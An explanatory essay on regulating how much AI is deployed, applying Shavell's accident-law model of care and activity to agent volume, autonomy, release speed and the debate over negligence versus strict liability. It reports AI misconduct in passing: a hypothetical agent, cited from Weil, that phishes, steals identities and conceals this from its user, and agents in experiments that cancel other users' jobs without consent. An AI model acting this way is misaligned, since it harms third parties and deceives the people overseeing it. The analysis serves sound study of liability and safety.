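# Regulating how much AI is deployed rather than how carefully it is built

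## Care and activity in the economics of accidents

The economics of accidents studies how legal rules change people's incentives to avoid harming one another. The harm from a risky activity depends on how carefully people do it, called the care level, and how much they do it, called the activity level. Motorists take care by slowing for bends and watching their mirrors, but however well they drive, each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Shavell (1980) drew the distinction between care and activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* and worked out what it means for the law. If drivers owe nothing for accidents as long as they drive properly, they will drive carefully but too much, taking the car out "on a mere whim".

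AI also has a care level and an activity level, though the line between them is less clear for software than for driving. Testing a model before release, or filtering its outputs, is care. Operators, the people or companies that put models to work, often use them as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions and do not only answer questions. The activity level includes how many tasks agents run, how freely they can act without human approval, and how quickly developers, the companies that train models, release stronger ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to be the main way of governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) until governments regulate more firmly in advance, and defends negligence as its main doctrine. It therefore matters a good deal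 whether negligence can regulate care, activity or both.

### Externalities and the two liability rules

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), applied the word to advanced AI because training and deploying it creates risks for third parties. A pedestrian hit by a taxi is also a third party. The driver and the passenger agree on a fare, and neither has a financial reason to consider the pedestrian's injuries unless the law gives them one.

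Liability takes two forms. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, a standard that lawyers call due care. The best-known statement of that standard comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1947 case that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that most judges and juries go by their sense of fairness rather than applying this test literally. But they do weigh risk against the trouble of avoiding it, and the results look roughly as if they were trying to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions. In the United States, negligence covers most accidents, and courts keep strict liability for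 certain dangerous activities, such as blasting.

### Shavell's model

The simplest model covers accidents that only the injurer can prevent, such as a burst water main flooding a basement or an aircraft crashing into a house. Accidents that both sides can prevent need a richer model, because the victims' behaviour also matters. The simplest model also assumes that injurers weigh costs and benefits, that they care about average costs rather than risk, that they can pay what they owe, and that courts cost nothing to run and measure care accurately. None of these assumptions is quite true, but they isolate the effect of the liability rule.

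The injurer makes two choices: $z$, the number of times it does the activity, and $x$, the money it spends on care each time. The probability of an accident on each occasion is $p(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. An accident does harm worth $h$ dollars, so $p(x)h$ is the expected harm per occasion: a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 2,000-dollar loss counts as 2 dollars. The total benefit from doing the activity $z$ times is $u(z)$, and each further occasion adds less to it than the one before. Society does best when the injurer's choices maximise

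$$u(z) - z\,(x + p(x)h)$$

which is the benefit of the activity less the cost of care and the expected harm, both of which grow in proportion to $z$. The 1980 article has the same idea in other letters. The form above is close to that of Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a later survey.

Care is the easier choice to solve. The activity level multiplies the whole bracket, so whatever $z$ is, the best $x$ is the one that makes $x + p(x)h$ as small as possible. Call it $x^*$. Up to that point a further dollar of care saves more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond it a further dollar saves less. With care settled, one more unit of activity costs society $x^* + p(x^*)h$ and brings a benefit of $u'(z)$, the increase in $u$ from that unit. Activity should therefore grow until

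$$u'(z) = x^* + p(x^*)h$$

Under strict liability, the injurer keeps the benefit of its activity, pays for care, and pays damages that average $p(x)h$ each time it acts. Its payoff is $u(z) - zx - zp(x)h$, which is the social expression with the bracket multiplied out. The same values maximise both, so the injurer chooses $x^*$ and the socially optimal $z$ on its own. The court needs to know the size of the harm but not what precautions the injurer took.

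Now take negligence, and suppose that courts set due care at exactly $x^*$. Spending more than $x^*$ gains the injurer nothing, since $x^*$ already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it becomes liable, and each occasion costs it $x + p(x)h$. That sum cannot be smaller than $x^* + p(x^*)h$, because $x^*$ is the choice that minimises it, and so it must be larger than $x^*$ alone. The injurer therefore spends $x^*$, just as under strict liability. But its payoff is now $u(z) - zx^*$. The harm that still happens has dropped out of its sums, and it expands the activity until

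$$u'(z) = x^*$$

Each further unit of activity is worth less than the last, so an injurer that stops at a lower value stops later. It does too much of the activity, even though it meets the legal standard every time.

The two stopping conditions differ by $p(x^*)h$, the expected harm that remains after proper care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a driver deciding whether to go shopping on a rainy night. Driving with proper care costs the driver 50 dollars in effort, and the trip still imposes 70 dollars of expected harm on others, so it is worth making only if the driver values it at more than 120 dollars. Under negligence, the driver goes whenever the trip is worth more than 50 dollars to them. Trips worth between 50 and 120 dollars are therefore made even though their total cost exceeds their value, and no court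 would find the driver at fault. If careful driving removed nearly all the danger, the expected harm would shrink towards zero, and so would the range of trips that shouldn't be made. The activity level therefore matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully.

### An example with agent tasks

Suppose a firm sells $z$ million agent tasks. After subtracting the cost of computing, one more task is worth $10 - z$ dollars to buyers, so this value falls from 10 dollars to zero at 10 million tasks. Rivals can offer the same service, so competition holds the price to the cost of a task. A task that goes wrong harms a third party. The firm can choose among three levels of care.

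| Care, dollars per task | Expected harm, dollars per task | Care plus harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The best level of care costs 1 dollar per task. The 3-dollar option is safer, but the extra 2 dollars removes only 1 dollar of harm. With the best care, each task costs society 3 dollars, so the right volume is where $10 - z = 3$, or 7 million tasks.

A strictly liable firm spends 1 dollar per task on care, expects to pay 2 dollars in damages, and charges 3 dollars, so buyers take 7 million tasks. Under negligence, the firm spends the same amount on care but owes no damages, so it charges 1 dollar. Buyers then take tasks until $10 - z = 1$, which gives 9 million. Each of the extra 2 million tasks costs society 3 dollars but is worth only 1 to 3 dollars to its buyer. The loss per task rises steadily from zero on the first extra task to 2 dollars on the last,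 averaging 1 dollar, so the total waste is 2 million dollars.

With no liability in the same market, the firm would take no care, the price would fall to zero, and buyers would run 10 million tasks. They would gain 50 million dollars and strangers would lose 50 million, for a net benefit of zero. Negligence raises the net benefit to 22.5 million dollars, and strict liability adds only another 2 million, for a total of 24.5 million, so most of the improvement comes from getting the firm to take the right amount of care.

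The share of the possible net benefit that is wasted depends on how much harm remains after firms take the best care. If the expected harm at the three care levels were 10, 4 and 3 dollars, the best care would still cost 1 dollar, but a task would cost society 5 dollars and the right volume would fall to 5 million. Under negligence the firm would still charge 1 dollar and sell 9 million tasks, because it would not pay for the harm to strangers. Doubling the remaining harm would quadruple the waste, to 8 million dollars out of a possible net benefit of 12.5 million. If the remaining harm were above 4.50 dollars a task, the 9 million tasks would do more harm than good overall, even though every firm was taking the right amount of care.

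Courts can partly make up for this by demanding more care. Shavell showed in 1980 that when the law cannot control the activity level, the best standard of due care is generally somewhat stricter than $x^*$. A little care beyond $x^*$ prevents almost as much harm as it costs, and by making each unit more expensive, it also reduces an activity that is too large. A large increase in care, however, can lower the net benefit. If courts in the first version of the example demanded 3 dollars of care, and firms complied, the price would be 3 dollars and the volume 7 million, the right number. But the net benefit would fall from 22.5 million dollars under the 1-dollar standard to 17.5 million, because firms would be spending heavily on precautions that are not worth their cost.

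Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Gilo and Guttel, in *Negligence and insufficient activity*, point out that the rule requires only precautions whose cost the risk justifies, so a party may limit its activity to avoid having to take an expensive precaution. For example, a company might run agent tasks for its own use, with the same falling values as before. Each task does 2 dollars of expected harm, and a filter costing 12 million dollars in total would remove that harm. A court would expect the filter only above 6 million tasks, where it prevents more harm than it costs. Just below 6 million tasks, without the filter, the company gains about 42 million dollars and owes nothing. At 10 million tasks with the filter, it would gain 38 million. The company therefore stays below 6 million tasks, although society would be 8 million dollars better off with the filter and the larger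 volume.

Shavell's model rules this out because it assumes that care costs the same on every occasion, so a company cannot spread one payment over many tasks. A lot of AI safety work is a one-off cost that can be spread this way, so the objection has some force. Still, a frontier developer that sells to a mass market is unlikely to stay small to avoid paying for testing, so too much activity seems the more likely error.

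### Buyers and strangers

The argument so far assumes that the harm falls on strangers. Shavell treats accidents that hurt the seller's own customers separately, because buyers can respond to danger by buying less. Under a negligence rule, careful taxi drivers set fares that cover their costs but leave out the harm to injured pedestrians, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. A restaurant that keeps a clean kitchen is likewise not liable for the food poisoning that happens anyway, and its menu prices leave that harm out. But diners who know the risk add it to the price when deciding whether to eat out, so they buy fewer meals than they would if the food were perfectly safe, which brings the number of meals to the right level.

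The agent example works the same way if the victim is the buyer, as when an agent deletes its own customer's files. Under negligence the price is 1 dollar, and a buyer who knows the risk adds 2 dollars of expected loss, so a task effectively costs 3 dollars and buyers take 7 million tasks. If buyers know how risky each particular seller is, even having no liability at all does no damage. The effective price of a task is 5 dollars from a seller that takes no care, 3 dollars from one that spends 1 dollar on care, and 4 dollars from one that spends 3 dollars, so buyers choose the seller that spends 1 dollar.

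It is rare for buyers to know that much. The table works out the volumes, in millions of tasks, for different states of knowledge.

| Who suffers the harm | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who know each seller's risk | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Buyers who know only the average risk | 7 | 7 | 5, with no care |
| Buyers who think the risk is half its true size | 7 | 8 | 7.5, with no care |
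| Strangers | 7 | 9 | 10, with no care |

When buyers know only the average risk and sellers face no liability, a seller that spent a dollar on care could not charge for it, because buyers could not tell its tasks from a careless rival's. So no seller takes care. Buyers correctly expect to lose 5 dollars a task and buy only 5 million tasks, which is the right number given the risk, though the service is more dangerous than it needs to be. A negligence rule fixes this by making sellers take care, but it does not correct buyers' mistakes about the size of the risk. If 2 dollars of harm per task remain after sellers take care, buyers who think the harm is 1 dollar will buy 8 million tasks, and buyers who think it is 4 dollars will buy only 5 million.

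Under strict liability these mistakes don't matter, because the price already includes the cost of the harm and the seller compensates whoever suffers it. Shavell notes an exception for harm that money cannot compensate. A diner who underrates the risk of dying from a meal, for example, will eat out too often under any liability rule.

How well buyers judge a risk varies with the product and the buyer. Shavell supposes in the 2002 chapters that people have a fair idea of the dangers of hammers and bicycles but a poor idea of the dangers of drugs and machines, and that firms that buy often and in bulk judge risks better than households. AI agents presumably belong with the drugs and machines. But a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a week will find out how often they go wrong, and can cut back. A person whose bank account is emptied by a stranger's agent has bought nothing, and so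 has no purchases to cut back. Better-informed buyers would not correct the amount of use for this kind of harm, and the price would include none of the harm that remains.

### Why courts leave the activity level out

In principle, a court could find someone negligent for doing something too often. If due care included a limit of 7 million tasks, a firm that sold 9 million would be negligent, and the excess would disappear. In practice, courts hardly ever reason this way. Shavell notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes negligence claims against a whole activity as uncommon, and he writes that firms are never found liable for having produced too much.

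Shavell's explanation is that courts lack the information. To judge care in the agent example, a court has to learn that 1 dollar of precaution removes 3 dollars of expected harm from a task, which engineers can testify to. To judge volume, it has to learn what the eight-millionth task, and every other task near the margin, was worth to its buyer. For a private driver, it would have to value the pleasure of an outing. For an industry, it would have to set output by comparing production costs with what consumers are willing to pay, which Shavell likens to planning production in a centrally planned economy.

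A court would also need to find out how much of the activity took place. A witness to a dog bite can say whether the dog was on its leash, but few people could say how many walks it had that month. This second difficulty may be mild for AI, since companies that bill by use keep exact counts. Even with those counts, a court would still not know how many tasks there ought to have been.

Even if a court knew the right output for each firm, holding firms to it would not be enough. Shavell reports the economist Mitchell Polinsky's point that if every firm kept to its proper output and paid nothing for the remaining harm, too many firms would enter the industry. The limit would have to cover the industry as a whole, and a lawsuit between one victim and one firm is poorly suited to setting it.

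The exceptions fit this explanation. Under the earlier *Restatement (Second)*, driving on a narrow, badly kept mountain road in snow or ice may be negligent, however careful the driver, unless the road is very useful. Someone who moves next to a known nuisance and then sues over it may also lose. In both cases the benefit of the activity is plainly small compared with the danger, so the court can tell that the right amount was none. Commercial AI services will seldom be so easy to judge, because most uses are worth something to the user.

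Shavell points out that negligence fails to regulate the activity level only because courts leave it out of the standard of care, and that the same problem affects anything else they leave out. One of his examples is how often a driver glances at the mirror. This is care in the ordinary sense, but no court can check it, so negligence does nothing to encourage it. His other example is a firm's research into safer technology. If courts do not ask how much of it a firm should have done, a firm under a negligence rule will do too little, even if it takes every known precaution. For a company building a new kind of AI system, that research may matter more than any precaution a court would think to ask about.

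## What "how much AI" means: volume, autonomy and release speed

Shavell's model measures activity with one number, $z$, such as the number of trips a driver makes. That works for driving because trips are much alike. But an AI task may be a two-line answer or an hour of unsupervised work on a company's servers, and the model doing it may be a year old or a week old. The activity level for AI therefore needs three measures: volume (how much people use models), autonomy (how much agents do without human approval) and release speed (how fast developers put stronger models to use).

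### Counting volume

The simplest measure of volume is the number of users. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. During 2026, CTV News reported that the company had passed 1 billion active users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September, gave a weekly figure of 1.2 billion, about 50% more than a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people also use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks the longer they have used it, so volume has probably grown faster than the number of users.

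Inference is the running of a trained model, and developers count and bill it in tokens, units of text a little shorter than a word. In October 2025, software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models was using 6 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion in a 2026 post, by which time ChatGPT's weekly users had grown only from 800 million to 900 million. These figures describe different products, but they show that use can grow much faster than the number of users. However, tokens measure computing, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses more of them than one that answers straight away, without necessarily putting anyone at more risk.

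Tasks come closest to Shavell's $z$, but they are hard for a developer to count. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, and one of its studies covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. When other companies build agents on its models, however, Anthropic sees only separate requests and has no reliable way to group them into sessions. Developers keep exact counts of tokens for billing, but a regulator who wanted to count tasks would also need records from the companies that build the agents.

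### Measuring autonomy

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposed scoring an agent's autonomy from its code, based on what the agent can affect and how much people oversee it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on usage logs, which, unlike code, show how people use an agent. Its results suggest that autonomy depends nearly as much on the user as on the model.

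One measure of autonomy is how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In Claude Code the median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. Runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that its models could already work more independently than users were letting them.

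Another measure is how often the agent acts without approval. Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. An agent can therefore become more autonomous without the developer releasing anything, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for it. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, and a rule that counted only approvals would miss this supervision.

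Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% were irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which are harder to supervise. These figures come from Claude's reading of the logs, which tended to overstate human involvement. They cover one developer's customers up to early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where running the code reveals many mistakes immediately. In law or medicine, a mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

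The longer an agent runs without a check, the more likely it is to make an error. If an agent makes a serious error once in every 1,000 actions on average, and the errors are independent, a run of 20 actions has a 2% chance of containing one, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance. How much damage follows depends on the agent's permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes three common ways of granting them: the user approves each action, a model reviews the actions automatically, or the user writes rules in advance, such as banning a certain kind of action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey that includes five commercial agents, found that companies tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control it. Constant requests have a drawback too. In interviews and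 a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent depends on time and fatigue, as well as on trust and how risky the task feels.

### Dating releases

Release speed consists of two intervals: the time from the end of training to first use inside the company, and the time from that first use to public release. Measuring them requires three dates, and normally only the release date is public. The second interval matters because staff may give a new model access to code and computers before anyone outside the company has tested it.

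Suppose a fault takes ten weeks of testing or use to find. A developer that releases after twelve weeks finds it in-house. If the developer releases after four weeks, the public has had the model for six weeks by the time the fault is found. The developer may run the same tests each week in both cases, but with the earlier release, more people use the model during testing.

### The rate and the total

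Total expected harm is the amount of use multiplied by the risk per use, or $z \times p(x)h$ in the notation of Shavell's model. Care lowers the risk per use, $p(x)h$, while growth raises the amount of use, $z$. If the risk per use falls by 30% while use grows by 50%, total expected harm rises by 5%, because $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$.

ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users, an increase of 50%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these rates by 800 million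 users, which gives 560,000 people a week for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent had since fallen by a hypothetical 30%, to 0.105%, 1.2 billion users would still include 1.26 million such people a week. At the old rate there would be 1.8 million.

Users showed these signs, but ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their distress. The developer has more control over how often the model responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, its main model at the time, cut the responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. Even with a 65% cut and 50% more users, the number of bad responses would fall to $0.35 \times 1.5$, or about half, of what it was. Use would have to nearly triple to cancel the improvement. More careful development can therefore more than offset growth in use for a while,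 though a company may not find an improvement of that size every year. OpenAI has continued to add protections, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact.

Rates this small are also much harder to measure reliably than the number of users. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of a 0.15% rate. OpenAI expects false positives because the rates are so low, and warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A reported fall of 30% could therefore come from safer conversations or from a new definition.

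### When the risk of each use grows

The multiplication above takes the risk per use as fixed, however much use there is. If the expected harm per use is instead $r(z)$, which rises with volume, total harm is $z\,r(z)$, and one more use adds

$$r(z) + z\,r'(z)$$

The extra term is the risk that a new use adds to all the others. If the risk per use is proportional to volume, doubling the volume quadruples the total harm, and one more use adds twice the average harm. A company that paid for its own accidents would still ignore most of the extra term if the other agents belonged to its rivals.

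Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose agents run a million tasks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 100 tasks will fail, almost certainly between 60 and 140. Suppose instead that all the copies share a flaw, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a rare event triggers it and all million tasks fail at once. Otherwise none fail. The average is still 100 failures, but the expected harm is probably higher, because a million simultaneous failures would overwhelm whoever had to repair the damage.

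Copies of an AI model can get in each other's way even when none of them is flawed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on a GPT model choose between two roads. When warned in one added sentence that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not lock onto one road. In mixed groups, the imbalance grew with the share of agents. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

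*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of similarity among agents. Groups of nine agents shared capacity for up to eight jobs. In some groups every agent's prompt contained the same number, and in others each agent had a different number. The full set of prompts was identical across the two conditions. With one model, Sol, the groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, and the groups with a common number completed 5.12. The agents chose the more popular option almost equally often in both conditions (158 and 160 times out of 216), so testing them one at a time would have shown no difference. The effect varies by model. Agents running on Haiku chose the same option whatever number they had.

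### Agents in teams

Agents increasingly work in groups, and a group can behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost.

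With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, software built by the team missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than software built by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and at most 5 for two weaker models. But in another task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation and still attract views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Stronger models are therefore not reliably better or worse in teams, and a good result on one task does little to predict the result on another.

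Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours shrank the gap by 84%, from 24 points to 4 across the models. The explanation fitted the recommender less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification worked best. The researchers tested only Claude models, and on tasks that made some failure unavoidable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work.

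That team had a common goal, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of those settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

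| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Programmers sharing a queue to merge code | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, where agents placed group food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

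The token-budget setting bears most directly on scale. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did, respectively, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Using teams also raises the measured volume of AI use. One pass through 74 of the scenarios by Opus 5 teams processed about 3.4 billion tokens, out of about 5.4 billion across all arrangements.

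Most of the losses in these experiments fell on the agents' own users, and simple fixes recovered much of them. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95%, above the single agent. For food orders, a software check that made the agent read its messages before paying fixed 73% of failed runs, compared with 46% for trying again. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference. So the risk per use need not rise with scale, but the fix depends on the setting. Someone also has to be able to impose it, and there may be no such person when strangers' agents meet on a public website.

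### When AI replaces something riskier

AI often replaces something else, and if that was more dangerous, more AI means less harm. This is an important objection to treating every extra use as added harm. Driverless cars are the best test, because there are good records of how often people crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five American urban areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

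The comparison has limitations, most of which Waymo lists itself. It leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. It covers too few miles to treat fatal crashes separately and doesn't adjust for time of day. The human crash rate is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, because there are no public data on taxi drivers, whom robotaxis most obviously replace. It is also adjusted upward for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Even if the true human rate were half the estimate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

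The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers overall and did worse only in Austin.

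Pooling all the miles also hides differences between software versions. Waymo says it doesn't split the data by version because that would leave too few crashes to draw conclusions from. At 4 million miles a week, a version that ran for four weeks would have about 11 injury crashes at the average rate. A version that was 50% more dangerous would have about 16, but an average version would have 16 or more by chance about one time in thirteen. The more often a developer replaces its software, the less anyone can learn from the crash record about the current version.

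A lower crash rate per mile reduces the total number of crashes only if enough driverless miles replace human-driven ones. Waymo estimated, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That estimate treats every driverless mile as replacing a human-driven one, but some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between passengers.

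| Driverless miles that replace human driving | Change in injury crashes per million driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 fewer |
| 50% | 1.2 fewer |
| 18% | none |
| 10% | 0.3 more |
| 0% | 0.7 more |

Waymo's service probably won't cause a net increase in crashes, because it only has to replace one human-driven mile for every 5.6 that it drives. That seems likely for something that works much like a taxi. Waymo reaches the same conclusion by arguing that crashes would rise only if its service increased total driving by over 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is wrong because it ignores how much human driving the service replaces. Any increase in driving would add crashes if robotaxis replaced no human driving, but total driving could grow more than fivefold before crashes rose if they replaced all of it.

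The same test applies to any use of AI. Use reduces harm if the share that replaces an older activity is greater than the AI's risk divided by the older activity's risk. For driving, that ratio is 0.18. The objection is strongest when people already do too much of the older activity, as with human driving under a negligence rule, because limiting the safer substitute sends them back to it. For most other uses of AI, nobody has comparable records for the older activity. A person in crisis who writes to ChatGPT might otherwise have called a helpline, told a friend or told nobody, and the result would be different for each.

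## Is releasing a risky model too little care or too much activity?

Negligence can limit how much AI developers deploy only if courts examine deployment decisions when they judge a developer's care. The way courts treat driving suggests that they won't, since they don't ask whether a trip was worth making. But releasing an AI model is a much bigger decision than taking a drive, and two American law professors, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, disagree about whether courts would examine it. American policy now depends partly on the answer. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say that American law may not cover agents that go rogue.

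### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts consider a narrow set of questions in negligence cases. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

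Weil says some failures of frontier models have no known precaution. *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil's manuscript of July 2026, attributes them to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. In an example from the 2025 article, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also hides what it is doing, so a careful user would not find out. To win against the developer, the victims would have to name a precaution the developer skipped that would have stopped the agent, and there may not be one.

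If so, a developer that has taken every precaution it knows of owes nothing, even if it knew they would not be enough. Weil thinks the responsible course may sometimes be to hold a model back until safety methods improve. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to do that. American courts already apply it to blasting and other activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as keeping a tiger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, relies on the same premise in promoting a model strict liability bill that treats frontier AI development as highly risky "even with safeguards in place".

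Even a developer that does not know how to train a behaviour out of a model can nearly always reduce the expected harm by limiting who gets the model, restricting what it can do, or waiting, so the claim that no precaution exists needs qualifying. Weil's argument depends on there being no known precaution except deploying less, and on courts not counting deploying less as a precaution.

Strict liability also does not cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. On Weil's account, someone who uses explosives or keeps a tiger is liable only for the foreseeable harms that make the activity dangerous. The argument therefore works only for kinds of harm that people can foresee, even if nobody can say which model will cause them or how to prevent them. Many AI risks probably meet this condition, since developers themselves have warned about them.

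Courts may not adopt Weil's remedy on their own. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Weil also thinks the law needs to change, and proposes three reforms in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

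### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan argues that courts can and will examine the decision to release. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk could be described as releasing too much, or as developing and releasing models carelessly. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. The choice doesn't decide whether the developer was negligent, because under existing law a defendant can be negligent simply for doing something that nobody can do without unreasonable risk to others.

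Two precedents support this. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a drug company's duty as a range, from warning patients, to giving stronger warnings, to taking the drug off the market. A company breaches the duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

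These cases establish the principle, but they set a demanding standard. The cricket club won because balls left the ground so rarely that the risk was small. The passage from *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, which hardly describes a model that helps millions of people, even if it sometimes does serious harm. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury can consider them. The *Restatement (Third)* allows for this when the complaint is only that a company made a product at all.

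Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would do the same for AI. People accept that a driver may take the longer, prettier route, but they do not similarly accept releasing a dangerous system on the grounds that its failures are hard to predict. Juries are also unlikely to distinguish care from activity. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, without making that distinction. A developer that argued in its defense that it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, which courts award for reckless indifference to others. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, likewise expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

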